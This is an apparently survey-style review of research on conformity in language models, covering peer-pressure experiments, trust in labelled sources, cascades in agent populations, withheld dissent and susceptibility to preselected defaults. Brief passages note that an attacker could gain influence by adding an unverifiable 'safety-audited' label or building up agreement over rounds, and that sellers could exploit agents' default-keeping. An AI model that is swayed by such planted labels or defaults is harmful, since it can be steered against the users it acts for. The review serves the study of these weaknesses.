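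Soffer and colleagues also replaced one of the seven wrong peers with an ally who gave the correct answer. In Asch's experiments, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. In the models, an ally without a label left it almost unchanged, at 14.1%. The effect of a labelled ally depended on its group:

| Wrong majority | No ally | Ally from the model's group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
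| Model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

If seven equally reliable peers answer independently, one dissenter reduces the majority's lead from seven votes to five, which is still very strong evidence. The benchmark therefore predicts a small fall in conformity, so the models' difference from Asch's participants is not in itself evidence of poor judgment. The collapse that Asch saw suggests his participants were reacting to something other than the number of votes, perhaps the discomfort of standing alone.

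Under the benchmark, a correct vote never makes the wrong answer more attractive, but it did in five of the 12 models, all with 14 billion parameters or fewer, when the ally who cast it had no label. It also did so on average when the ally came from the other group and contradicted the model's own group. The second effect would make sense only if the model had reason to think that members of the other group were wrong more often than chance.

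In models with 27 billion parameters or more, conformity fell with each added ally, from 7.1% with none to 0.3% with four. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, it stayed at 10% to 14% with up to two allies, then fell to 6.0% with three and 2.9% with four, at which point the allies outnumbered the wrong peers. The smaller models seem to have followed something close to a majority rule, while the larger models gave more weight to what they already knew.

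A safety credential affected conformity more than the other labels did. The prompt described some peers as "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" systems and others as lacking that status. Even when the prompt didn't mention the model's own status, conformity was 19.6% with credentialed peers and 6.2% with uncredentialed ones. When the prompt also gave the model the credential, conformity to a credentialed majority was 23.5%, and it rose to 35.8% when an uncredentialed ally gave the correct answer. A safety audit might be weak evidence of honesty, but it has little to do with whether a peer can answer a science question. The model also could not verify the credential, so an attacker could gain influence by adding the label.

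Asking the models to reason before answering halved baseline conformity, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the label effects. With colour labels, the models still conformed slightly more to their own group (8.0%) than to the other (4.8%). Because the peers were wrong in every scored trial, the experiment can't show whether reasoning improved the models' judgment of peers or only made them less likely to follow them. For the same reason, distrust of the other group looks beneficial here, although it would be harmful wherever that group was right.

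### Experts, friends and other models

Other labels, such as "domain expert", do carry information. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes/no question. That answer was randomly chosen to be right half the time, so the group's opinion carried no information on average. When nine experts gave a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models gave the same answer 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the group was nine other models. The figures were 39.0% and 15.5% on questions that need several reasoning steps, and 63.9% and 38.7% on moral judgments. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

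The prompt said that nine experts agreed, and the models had no way of knowing that the experts were guessing. Someone who believed the prompt should usually defer to them. The experiment therefore measures how much weight the models give the respondents' label, which the benchmark can convert into an assumed reliability. For Llama 3.3 70B on reading comprehension, nine wrong experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97, nine other models by 3.70 and nine friends by 2.31. Shifts of this size would be correct if the respondents answered independently and each expert was right about 71% of the time, each model 60% and each friend 56%.

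We can't tell whether these weights are right. The four tested models answered about 88% of the reading questions correctly on their own, so a reliability of 60% for other models looks much too low. But if the models' errors correlate at 0.5, nine of them count as only 1.8 independent votes, and at 88% reliability those votes are worth about 3.6, close to the observed shift. The same behaviour can therefore look like excessive distrust or a correct allowance for shared mistakes, depending on what the experimenter assumes. A response can be called an error only if the prompt states both how reliable the other models are and how strongly their errors correlate.

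In a second experiment, one human and one model gave opposite answers. The models rarely changed the answer they had given alone. When they did, they moved towards a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset, but towards a friend in only 28% to 40%. Together with the results of Zhong and colleagues, this suggests that models rely on a source's label when they lack information about its accuracy. When the prompt gave the same accuracy for humans and AIs, the models treated them alike.

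### Track records and the decision to rely

An agent that works with the same peers repeatedly can learn how reliable they are. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark that imitates a quiz contest. The prompt shows the model's and its peers' answers from earlier rounds, then a new question that the peers have already answered. KAIROS varies the peers' "trust level" from 0% to 100%, which is the share of earlier rounds in which they agreed with the model, whether or not they were right.

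Agreement with oneself is a weak guide to accuracy. A peer that has always agreed with a model has been exactly as accurate as the model, so its record is a reason to trust it only if the model is usually right, and it probably shares the model's mistakes. The models still gave past agreement considerable weight. When peers contradicted a correct answer from Qwen2.5-14B with the wrong option that it found least plausible, the model kept its answer 73.6% of the time if the peers had never agreed with it before, but only 51.2% if they always had. Past agreement had a much smaller effect when the peers were right, raising the share of wrong answers that the model corrected only from 67.1% to 72.5%.

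In KAIROS, a model becomes easier to mislead after a period of agreement, which an attacker could create over several rounds. KAIROS can't show whether a model learns how competent its peers are, because they don't build up a record of right and wrong answers as they did in the BenchForm experiments.

In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) tested whether newer models can use a partner's record to make good decisions. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios, each with three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The prompt gives every probability and cost, so a program can calculate the best action at each stage.

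In one scenario, a partner has a 70% chance of being good at jobs of type X. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. If the first X job succeeds, the chance that the partner is good rises to 87.5%. A software change may then alter the partner's ability, which lowers that chance to 72.5% and gives the final X job a 73.5% chance of success. A failure would cost 12, so delegating the job has an expected loss of 3.18, and the model should delegate instead of paying 3.5 for a guaranteed backup. If the first job fails, the backup is better. The partner's result on an intervening job of type Y should make no difference, since its abilities in the two areas are independent.

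GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, compared with 56.5% to 81.5% for the other six models. Most of those six still responded to evidence in the right direction. In 36 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the partner's history or in how the evidence arose, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its action as it should have, but it chose the best action in both scenarios in only 31 pairs. After a partner's success, for instance, it moved to a more protective contract when the basic one was cheaper, and after a failure it chose a costly guarantee when a performance contract would have been enough. In one type of case where checking wasn't worth the fee, it paid for a check 29 times out of 32, sometimes when no result could have changed its next decision.

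To find out whether the models were misjudging their partners, Chu and Huang gave them the correct probabilities in 24 of the scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six decisions but made mistakes on five it had previously got right. GPT-6 Luna corrected four and made three new mistakes. For these models, much of the difficulty lay in choosing an action once they knew how reliable the partner was. The prompts stated every probability, so they gave the models more information than a real collaboration would, and each model went through each scenario only once.

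### Counting the same evidence twice

Shao and colleagues tested how current models handle correlated reports. Two sources each sent three reports on a yes/no question, and the prompt disclosed how reliable the reports were and how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. The models answered once without guidance and once with an instruction to count only the earliest report from each source. Shao and colleagues scored each answer by its squared distance from the exact probability.

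When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their average error rose by 0.044. That increase equals the error the rule itself makes by discarding good evidence, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost exact. Claude Haiku 5.5's error also rose with the instruction when the reports were independent, by 0.030, but fell by the same amount when they were pure copies. Its uninstructed answers to the copied reports must therefore have been off by at least 17 percentage points in a typical case, probably because it counted the copies as separate evidence. People often make this mistake too, which economists call correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites several studies of it.

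The strongest models can combine reports correctly when a prompt supplies the numbers, at least where the reports are independent. In practice, prompts seldom state how correlated the reports are, so a model has to notice that two peers share a source and then act on it. According to Shao and colleagues, *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) is one of two studies showing that models can recognise such cues without using them.

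Models respond in broadly the right way to the size of a majority, the difficulty of a question and the reliability stated in a prompt, so in these respects their conformity resembles a working heuristic. However, smaller models handle a dissenter badly, and most models are too cautious with strong evidence. Models also misuse group labels and cannot reliably discount peers that share their mistakes. Failing to discount such peers matters more than misusing labels when agents work together, because copies of the same model are especially likely to agree and their agreement is especially weak evidence.

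## What conformity does to a group of models

Following the majority can be the best rule for each agent and still make the group less accurate. An agent that copies its peers adds a vote but no new information, and later agents usually can't tell a copied answer from an independent one.

### How a cascade starts

In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee published a model of people who choose one after another, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of model with a new restaurant. Each customer has a private hint about the restaurant's quality and sees what earlier customers chose, but not their hints. Customers take the option more likely to be right, and follow their own hint if both are equally likely.

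Suppose the restaurant is good, but at the start customers think it is equally likely to be good or bad. Each customer gets a hint that is right two times in three, and the first two hints happen to be wrong.

| Customer | Private hint | Chance that it is good, from earlier choices | Chance after adding the hint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | 50% | 33% | stay away |
| 2 | bad | 33% | 20% | stay away |
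| 3 | good | 20% | 33% | stay away |
| 4 | good | 20% | 33% | stay away |

The first two customers stay away, which reveals that their hints were bad, because either would have gone in with a good one. The third customer has a good hint, but it cancels only one of the two bad ones, so this customer stays away too. The third customer would also have stayed away with a bad hint, so the fourth learns nothing from that choice. Everyone who follows is in the same position and avoids a good restaurant, although most of them have good hints. Economists call this an information cascade.

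In this example, a cascade begins as soon as one option leads by two choices, and it settles on the wrong option one time in five. A late customer who imitates is therefore right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for one who relies on the hint alone. The 80% doesn't rise as more customers join the cascade. If 25 customers had each followed their own hint and then voted, the majority would have been right about 96% of the time.

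Anyone who controls the hints can exploit this. After one customer has gone in, the restaurant has a 67% chance of being good. If a recommendation system then gives the next customer a hint that is right only 60% of the time, even a hint that the restaurant is bad can't outweigh the first customer's choice, so a cascade in the restaurant's favour begins at once. Arghal and colleagues show that a system with a stake in the outcome sometimes does best by making its hints vaguer, without lying.

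### Runaway hits

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for similar dynamics in large populations of models. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people sample and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and gave the agents only titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented persona with favourite genres, and it picked four titles, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked.

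The team ran 17 separate populations, or "worlds", for each of 13 models. In one world, 1,440 agents saw no recommendation counts, so their choices measure each song's own appeal. Eight worlds of 720 agents saw the counts, and another eight also saw the songs ranked by them. Agents could recommend a song only after opening its lyrics, so an early lead brought a song more readers, who then added more recommendations.

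In every model, the counts made recommendations diverge from the songs' appeal. Hashemi and colleagues measured this by comparing each song's share of recommendations with its share in the world without counts. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the Music Lab participants when agents saw only counts, and four times as much when they also saw a ranking. GPT-5 came close to the human figure in the ranked worlds, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. Parallel worlds of the same model also ended up with different hits. In the ranked worlds of all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did.

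More capable models diverged less. The rank correlation between divergence and a composite benchmark score was −0.85 in the ranked worlds and −0.55 in the others, where it fell just short of statistical significance. YS found no such relationship, perhaps because its prompts asked the objecting agents to fit in.

Human cascades usually corrected themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and correlated each half with the songs' appeal. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The average rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in worlds with counts alone and from 0.58 to 0.66 in worlds with a ranking. Among the models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change in the ranked worlds was close to zero. The models might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

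The results for agents and people are only roughly comparable. Music Lab participants heard the songs and chose how many to sample, while the agents read lyrics and could open only four songs. Hashemi and colleagues say that only a matched human experiment could rule out such differences as the reason agents and people behaved differently. People also favour whatever is at the top of a list, which most of the models hardly did, so the ranked worlds may overstate how strongly people respond to popularity itself. Because titles say little about lyrics, popularity counts were a reasonable guide to what to read. When agents could open 12 songs, divergence and unpredictability both fell, though the main patterns remained.

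### Predicting a cascade from one agent

A developer could prevent some cascades if tests on a single agent showed when they would occur. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated how four political posts spread among 1,000 agents that all ran the small model Mistral 7B. A few agents start by sharing a post. The prompt tells every other agent to maximise engagement and states how many of the accounts it follows support the post. Each of these agents shares the post or declines, and decides again whenever more of its contacts have shared it.

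Baumann and Starnini first measured one agent's probability of sharing, f(m, k), when m of its k contacts have shared. They repeated the query 200 times for each combination, which came to about two million queries per post. Because an agent gets a new decision each time m grows, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is

1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

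If the first three probabilities are 10%, 20% and 30%, for instance, the agent has about a 50% chance of having shared after three exposures. When Baumann and Starnini put these values into a standard theory of how behaviour spreads through networks, it closely predicted the final size of the simulated cascades and how many initial sharers it took to start a large one.

The prediction worked only because the researchers had measured the effect of the number of contacts. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared the post at most 1% of the time, whereas one with 20 sharers among 100 contacts shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. If contacts who haven't shared the post count as votes against it, 20 in 100 is a weaker endorsement than 2 in 10 under the Bayesian benchmark. If they haven't seen it, only the number of sharers should matter. The model's behavior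 didn't exactly match either rule.

Baumann and Starnini also replaced these measurements with one average curve for all agents. The errors were largest in networks where a few agents have very many contacts. There, the average curve predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would set off a large cascade, but a large cascade actually needed 4% to 13% of the agents to share at the start.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the full method's success is less surprising than it sounds, because their agents have no memory and see only the post and two numbers. They tested one model with one prompt. Sharing rates also differed between posts in ways that would be hard to guess. When one of its three contacts had shared the post, the agent shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

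### Conventions

In some groups, the only goal is to agree. For example, it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on as long as they all choose the same one, so copying others has no downside. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this case with groups of 24 copies of the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions, and the prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a larger group.

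All four models settled on a single letter for the whole group, and groups of 200 did so too. In a version with only the letters Q and M, Llama-3.1-70B showed the simple behaviour behind this agreement, keeping its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switching 97.3% of the time after a mismatch.

The groups also developed preferences that individual agents had not shown at the start. Llama-3.1-70B chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, which is not significantly different from 50%, but 56.3% of the time by its third, because it treated mirror-image histories differently. After one particular pair of mismatches it chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Agents then saw M more often in successful rounds, which strengthened the preference. Testing single agents without any history would not have revealed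 this preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added "committed" agents that always used the other letter. The share of the group needed to overturn a settled convention depended on the model and the letter, ranging from 2% for Llama-3-70B to 67% for Llama-2-70B. In comparable experiments with people, it was about 25%. Groups of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents.

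Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known ending. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that the models the team questioned all took the prompt for a two-player game, in which the best strategy is to keep the first letter that works. If agents followed this strategy rigidly, different pairs would stick to different letters and the group would never agree. A model replaying a known ending would also not give up a settled convention for a minority's letter.

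These are good reasons to doubt that the models had memorised the group's behaviour. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that the habit of repeating what worked may still come from training text. Even then, it would count as a working heuristic here, because it produces the matches that the game rewards. But all the letters were equally good, so the experiment can't show whether a group would leave a bad convention for a better one.

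### Discussion against a vote

Most teams of agents work on questions that have a right answer. Suppose five agents answer a yes/no question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. Their majority is then right 68% of the time, so the agents become more accurate if they all adopt its answer. If each agent has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adopting its answer makes them less accurate. Conforming is no better than a simple vote in either case. Discussion can be better if the agents who are right speak up and convince enough others to overturn a wrong majority.

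Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, calculate when this is possible. Their mathematical model depends mainly on the accuracy of a single agent before discussion and on the withholding rate c, which is the probability that an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. An agent that withholds its view has probability a of coming to believe the answer it stated. An agent that speaks up may reconsider when others disagree, and so may the agents that hear it. The net correction rate γ measures how much these changes favour the right answer.

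Consider a few agents with the right answer in a group that is almost unanimously wrong. In each round, withholding shrinks their number by a fraction c × a, and open dissent increases it by (1 − c) × γ. The right answer spreads only if the gain exceeds the loss, that is, if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55. It would rise to 0.86 if agents adopted their stated answers only 10% of the time. As long as γ is positive, a group that already agrees on the right answer keeps it whatever the withholding rate, because nobody has dissent to withhold. The harm from conformity therefore occurs in groups that start out mostly wrong.

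To estimate these rates from conversation logs, Mansuri and colleagues ask each agent for a private answer in every round. When an agent's previous private answer differs from the visible majority's, they record whether it publicly states the majority's answer and whether its new private answer has also changed. They get γ by comparing how often agents facing dissent change from wrong to right with how often they change from right to wrong. A statistical model then gives a range of plausible values for c and c*.

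In the main test, five agents chose which of two candidates to hire. Their shared briefing favoured the weaker candidate, and they could see that the other was stronger only by pooling their private notes. Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models with instructions to be honest, with instructions to value cohesion and with neither. The models that reason before answering were above their thresholds in all three conditions. They withheld less than the other models, but their thresholds were low because they often adopted the majority's answer in private too. The further a team was above its threshold, the less it gained from discussion.

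The word "withholding" is partly misleading, because the count includes agents that the discussion persuaded. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers replaced every agent's public answer with its private one. This helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models' private and public answers already matched, because their agents had changed their private answers too, much like Huang and colleagues' agents. When the researchers forced every agent to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared in all four models.

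Results on other tasks depended on how much a single agent's evidence could prove. Discussion helped a lot on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option and so gives its holder a good reason to disagree. It helped little on a medical benchmark where even the crucial clue is weak compared with the shared case description. On a third benchmark, γ was negative in every setting, so the threshold was zero, yet discussion still helped. Mansuri's equations underestimate how often teams recover from a wrong majority because they track only answers, and those recoveries happened when agents shared their clues.

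## How preselected options pull a model's choice

An agent can also give up its own choice when no other agents are present. Many of the forms and web pages it handles for a user have options already selected, and it has to decide whether to keep them.

### Why people keep defaults

Defaults affect how people save and whether they become organ donors. When US employers enrolled new staff in a retirement plan automatically instead of waiting for them to sign up, participation rose from 49% to 86%, according to a 2001 study that Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) cite in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*. One explanation is that changing a default takes effort, so people put it off. Another is that people take a default as advice. In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006), Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein argued that choosers infer that whoever set the default recommends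 it. A new employee may assume, for instance, that the company wouldn't enrol everybody in a bad plan. A preselected option may also attract attention, so that people never look properly at the alternatives.

Whether keeping a default is sensible depends on why the chooser keeps it. Saving effort is reasonable when the options differ little, but attention to an option is not by itself a reason to prefer it. Following implied advice is reasonable when whoever set the default knows more than the chooser and, as Gigerenzer and Brighton's condition requires, shares the chooser's aims. A pharmacy's standard dose usually meets both conditions. An airline that preselects travel insurance doesn't share the passenger's aims, because it earns money when the passenger keeps the insurance.

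The effort explanation hardly applies to a language model, since writing a different number takes it no more work than repeating the one on the form, though an agent in a browser does save a click by keeping the default. A model that keeps a default is therefore probably either treating it as advice or being drawn to text already in its prompt. The second possibility resembles the finding by Zhu and colleagues that a list of identical answers influenced models more than a single sentence stating the same fact did.

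### Early tests with the status quo

In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser showed that people choose an option more often when it is described as the current state of affairs, a tendency called status quo bias. In one of their questions, respondents choose among four splits of a commission's budget between car safety and highway safety. John Horton put this question to GPT-3 in the first version of a paper in 2023. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) repeat it in the current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, with GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Claude models and DeepSeek. They gave each simulated respondent one of 12 opinions about car and highway safety and presented each split in turn as the current budget.

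All five models favoured the current split. Horton and colleagues report the effect as a coefficient in a statistical model of choice, which can be converted to a probability. If the four splits were otherwise equally attractive, a model without the bias would pick the current one 25% of the time. GPT-4 would pick it 46% of the time and GPT-4o, which had the weakest bias, 31%. The models also chose a split less often the further it was from the current one.

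These results have two limitations. The question is well known, so the models may have read about its outcome in training. Favouring the current budget also isn't necessarily a mistake, because somebody presumably had a reason for it and changing it has costs.

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) first had a chatbot put the budget question to people. When an equal split was the current budget, 14% chose to give 60% to cars and 40% to highways. The share was 23% when neither split was the current budget, and 51% when the 60/40 split was. The researchers then gave models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked the models to predict the participant's choice. They report that the models closely reproduced the human biases. Predicting a bias is different from having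 one, but the result does mean that these models can draw on the human pattern when they choose for themselves.

### A default that is usually worth keeping

A default can help or harm a chooser only if some choices are better than others. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which the score shows which choices are better. Frederick Callaway and colleagues designed the game for a 2023 study of how nudges affect people. A nudge steers a choice by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them.

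The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding between 0 and 10 of every type of prize. The player can see how many points each type is worth, and these values always add up to 30. The contents of the baskets are hidden behind boxes, and the player loses 2 points for each box opened. In half of the games, the player can first accept a recommended basket without opening any boxes. This default is the basket with the most prizes, whatever the prizes are worth, and the instructions explain this rule. A player who declines continues with the normal game.

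The contents of the two baskets below and the prize values in the first game come from an example in the game's instructions. Only the prize values differ in the second game.

| Prize | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Points each, first game | Points each, second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| E | 6 | 5 | 3 | 26 |
| **Number of prizes** | 23 | 31 | | |
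| **Worth in the first game** | 129 | 182 | | |
| **Worth in the second game** | 173 | 156 | | |

The default is basket 2 in both games, because it has more prizes. In the first game, accepting it is the right choice and earns 182 points. In the second, nearly all the value is in prize E, and basket 1 has one more E prize than basket 2. A player who declines the default, opens the two E boxes for 4 points and takes basket 1 earns 169 points, 13 more than by accepting the default. The prize values are visible from the start, so a careful player should accept the default more readily when the values are similar and look inside the baskets when one prize is worth much more than the others.

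Cherep and colleagues tested eight models and compared them with Callaway's human participants. The first column of figures shows how often each player ended up with the default basket when the game offered one. The other columns show average earnings after the cost of opening boxes.

| Player | Took the default basket | Points without the offer | Points with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 160.9 | 174.9 |
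| GPT-4o | 100% | 162.7 | 179.5 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 158.9 | 179.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 148.3 | 179.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 146.5 | 179.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 151.1 | 177.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 90% | 163.0 | 178.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 90% | 159.6 | 175.6 |

Without an offer, people picked the same basket 51% of the time, so the default had a large effect on them too. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku reacted more strongly, and their identical earnings are consistent with all three accepting every offer. GPT-4o mini, which isn't in the table, earned the same 179.5 points.

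Models can be "hypersensitive" compared with people without earning fewer points. A random choice earns 150 points on average and perfect play earns 183.6. The models that always accepted the preselected option came close to that maximum and earned slightly more than people, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accepting helped the weakest players most. Without a preselected option, GPT-4o mini opened so many boxes that it earned only 143 points, less than a random choice.

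But this environment makes accepting defaults indiscriminately look better than it is, because the default basket was nearly always a good one. Neither people nor most models accepted the offer noticeably more often when the default was the best basket. Gemini 1.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. Unless its prompt included examples of human play, it declined every offer, and it often chose the same basket after paying to open boxes.

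Cherep and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step and showing them 12 games played by people. The human examples made GPT-4o, o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro open boxes more like people do, but neither method removed the models' sensitivity to nudges.

A second nudge tests judgment better than the default does. In some games, the prompt pointed out a randomly chosen basket and revealed its box with the highest count, such as eight A prizes. Almost any basket looks attractive when described by its best box, so this suggestion is much weaker evidence than the default. People took the suggested basket 37% of the time and earned about as much as they did without a suggestion. The models took it between 62% and 99% of the time, and all of them earned significantly less than people. GPT-4o earned 171 points without a suggestion and at most 159 with one. Models that accept both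 the default and the suggestion are not weighing either carefully as evidence.

The remaining nudges had mixed effects. When the suggestion came after the model had chosen, most models still accepted it more often than people did, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-mini accepted it less often. When boxes for one prize were cheaper to open, people were better than the models at ignoring the discount if that prize was worth little. Opening six boxes in advance, including three that a model of human decision-making had selected as most useful, raised the earnings of people and some language models.

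### Preselected products in an online shop

The basket game uses only text, but agents increasingly work by reading screens and clicking buttons. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, ran 3,600 such agents in a simulated online grocery. The user asked each agent to look at the products for a meal with friends and select the one it preferred in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta, with two products per category. In one version of the shop, one product in each category was already selected. Half of the agents saw one set of products preselected and the other half saw the alternative set, so agents unaffected by the default would end up with the preselected product half the time on average.

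Agents without reasoning kept the preselected product about 92% of the time, and agents set to reason extensively kept it about 86% of the time. For the rate to reach 92%, agents must have kept even the less popular set of products in roughly 84% of cases or more, so the default overrode whatever leanings they had. All six models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed the effect. Smaller models were more susceptible than larger ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the default every time. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents reacted more strongly than the people in the experiment they modelled the shop on.

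Reasoning made the largest difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which kept the default 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, about the rate expected by chance. In another version of the shop, a label marked the product with the highest customer satisfaction in each category. The labeled products received 96% of choices without reasoning and 98% with it. Customer satisfaction is evidence about quality, so following that label can be sensible in a way that following an unexplained tick is not.

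It is hard to say whether keeping the default was a mistake in this shop. The user gave no criteria, the two products in each category were similar, and leaving the default saved a click, so an agent with no preference lost nothing by keeping it. A better test would have the user ask for, say, the cheapest product while the shop preselects a more expensive one. Halimeh and colleagues didn't include such a condition.

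In a shop, it is especially doubtful that whoever sets the default wants what the chooser wants, because sellers profit from what agents buy. Sellers may already be adapting to agents. Frey and Ethayarajh analysed more than six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select each product, then measured how much reading the listing helped another model predict the decision. Listings written after ChatGPT's release were 0.143 bits more informative about the decision than earlier ones, which is over 40% of the largest possible increase. A separate study found little or no change in how informative the listings were to people.

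That research is observational and covers the text of listings, not preselected options. A more informative listing can also make an agent reject a product more reliably, so the result doesn't show that sellers have learned to make agents buy. Still, sellers who adjust their descriptions to agents, deliberately or by copying successful competitors, could adjust their defaults too, and an agent that keeps 92% of preselected products would be easy to exploit.

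### How much probability a pre-filled number attracts

Choice rates show how often a model ends up with the default, but a model might have chosen the same option anyway. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, therefore read off the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer. Their main measure is

net pull of a value = probability when the value is pre-filled − probability with no default

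If a model gives the number 26 a probability of 5% with no default and 65% when the prompt pre-fills it, the net pull is 0.60. A value near 0 means the default had little effect, and a negative value means it made the model less likely to choose that option.

The experiment used two four-player games. In the resource game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared stock. A player who takes x tokens, when the group takes X in total, earns x × (2.3 − 0.025X), so every token is worth less when others take more. The prompt showed the models a table of group rewards and pre-filled one of six values.

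| Pre-filled value | Why the researchers chose it | Each player's earnings if all four take it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes nothing | 0 |
| 11 | close to the best outcome for the group | 13.2 |
| 18 | close to the point where no player gains by changing alone | 9.0 |
| 23 | the selfish default in an earlier experiment with people | 0 |
| 26 | no benchmark recommends it | −7.8 |
| 30 | the maximum, which makes the resource collapse | −21.0 |

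In the second game, players make contributions instead. Each player starts with 50 units and contributes between 0 and 30 of them. If the group contributes at least 60, everybody keeps their whole private account. Otherwise, they keep only a tenth of it. A fair share is 15, and the pre-filled values were 0, 15 and 30.

Seven models played each game once, with no information about the other players' choices. Montero-Porras and colleagues turned off reasoning in the GPT models and told every model to return only its choice. The results therefore show the models' immediate responses, which might differ if the models worked through the payoffs first. The method also requires access to the models' probabilities, which excluded Claude and Gemini.

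One of four sentences followed the pre-filled number. The table shows the sentences for a default of 18 and the average net pull over all models and default values.

| Wording | Sentence | Resource game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Explicit | "The value 18 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
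| Permissive | "A value of 18 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| Instructive | "The system suggests 18; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

On average, models in both games were more likely to choose an option when it was the default, and this effect was weakest when the sentence was permissive. Individual models differed widely, however. The next table gives each model's average net pull with the neutral sentence, then the probability that it chose 26 in the resource game when the prompt pre-filled that number.

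| Model | Net pull, resource game | Net pull, threshold game | 26, neutral | 26, explicit | 26, permissive | 26, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.99 | no data | no data |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
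| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.00 |

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than which model is choosing. The resource game partly supports this, since a small change in wording moved Qwen from choosing 26 about a quarter of the time to choosing it almost always. In the threshold game, the model mattered at least as much as the wording. Gemma ignored the default under all four wordings and GPT-5.4 nearly did, while Llama followed it almost completely under the neutral wording.

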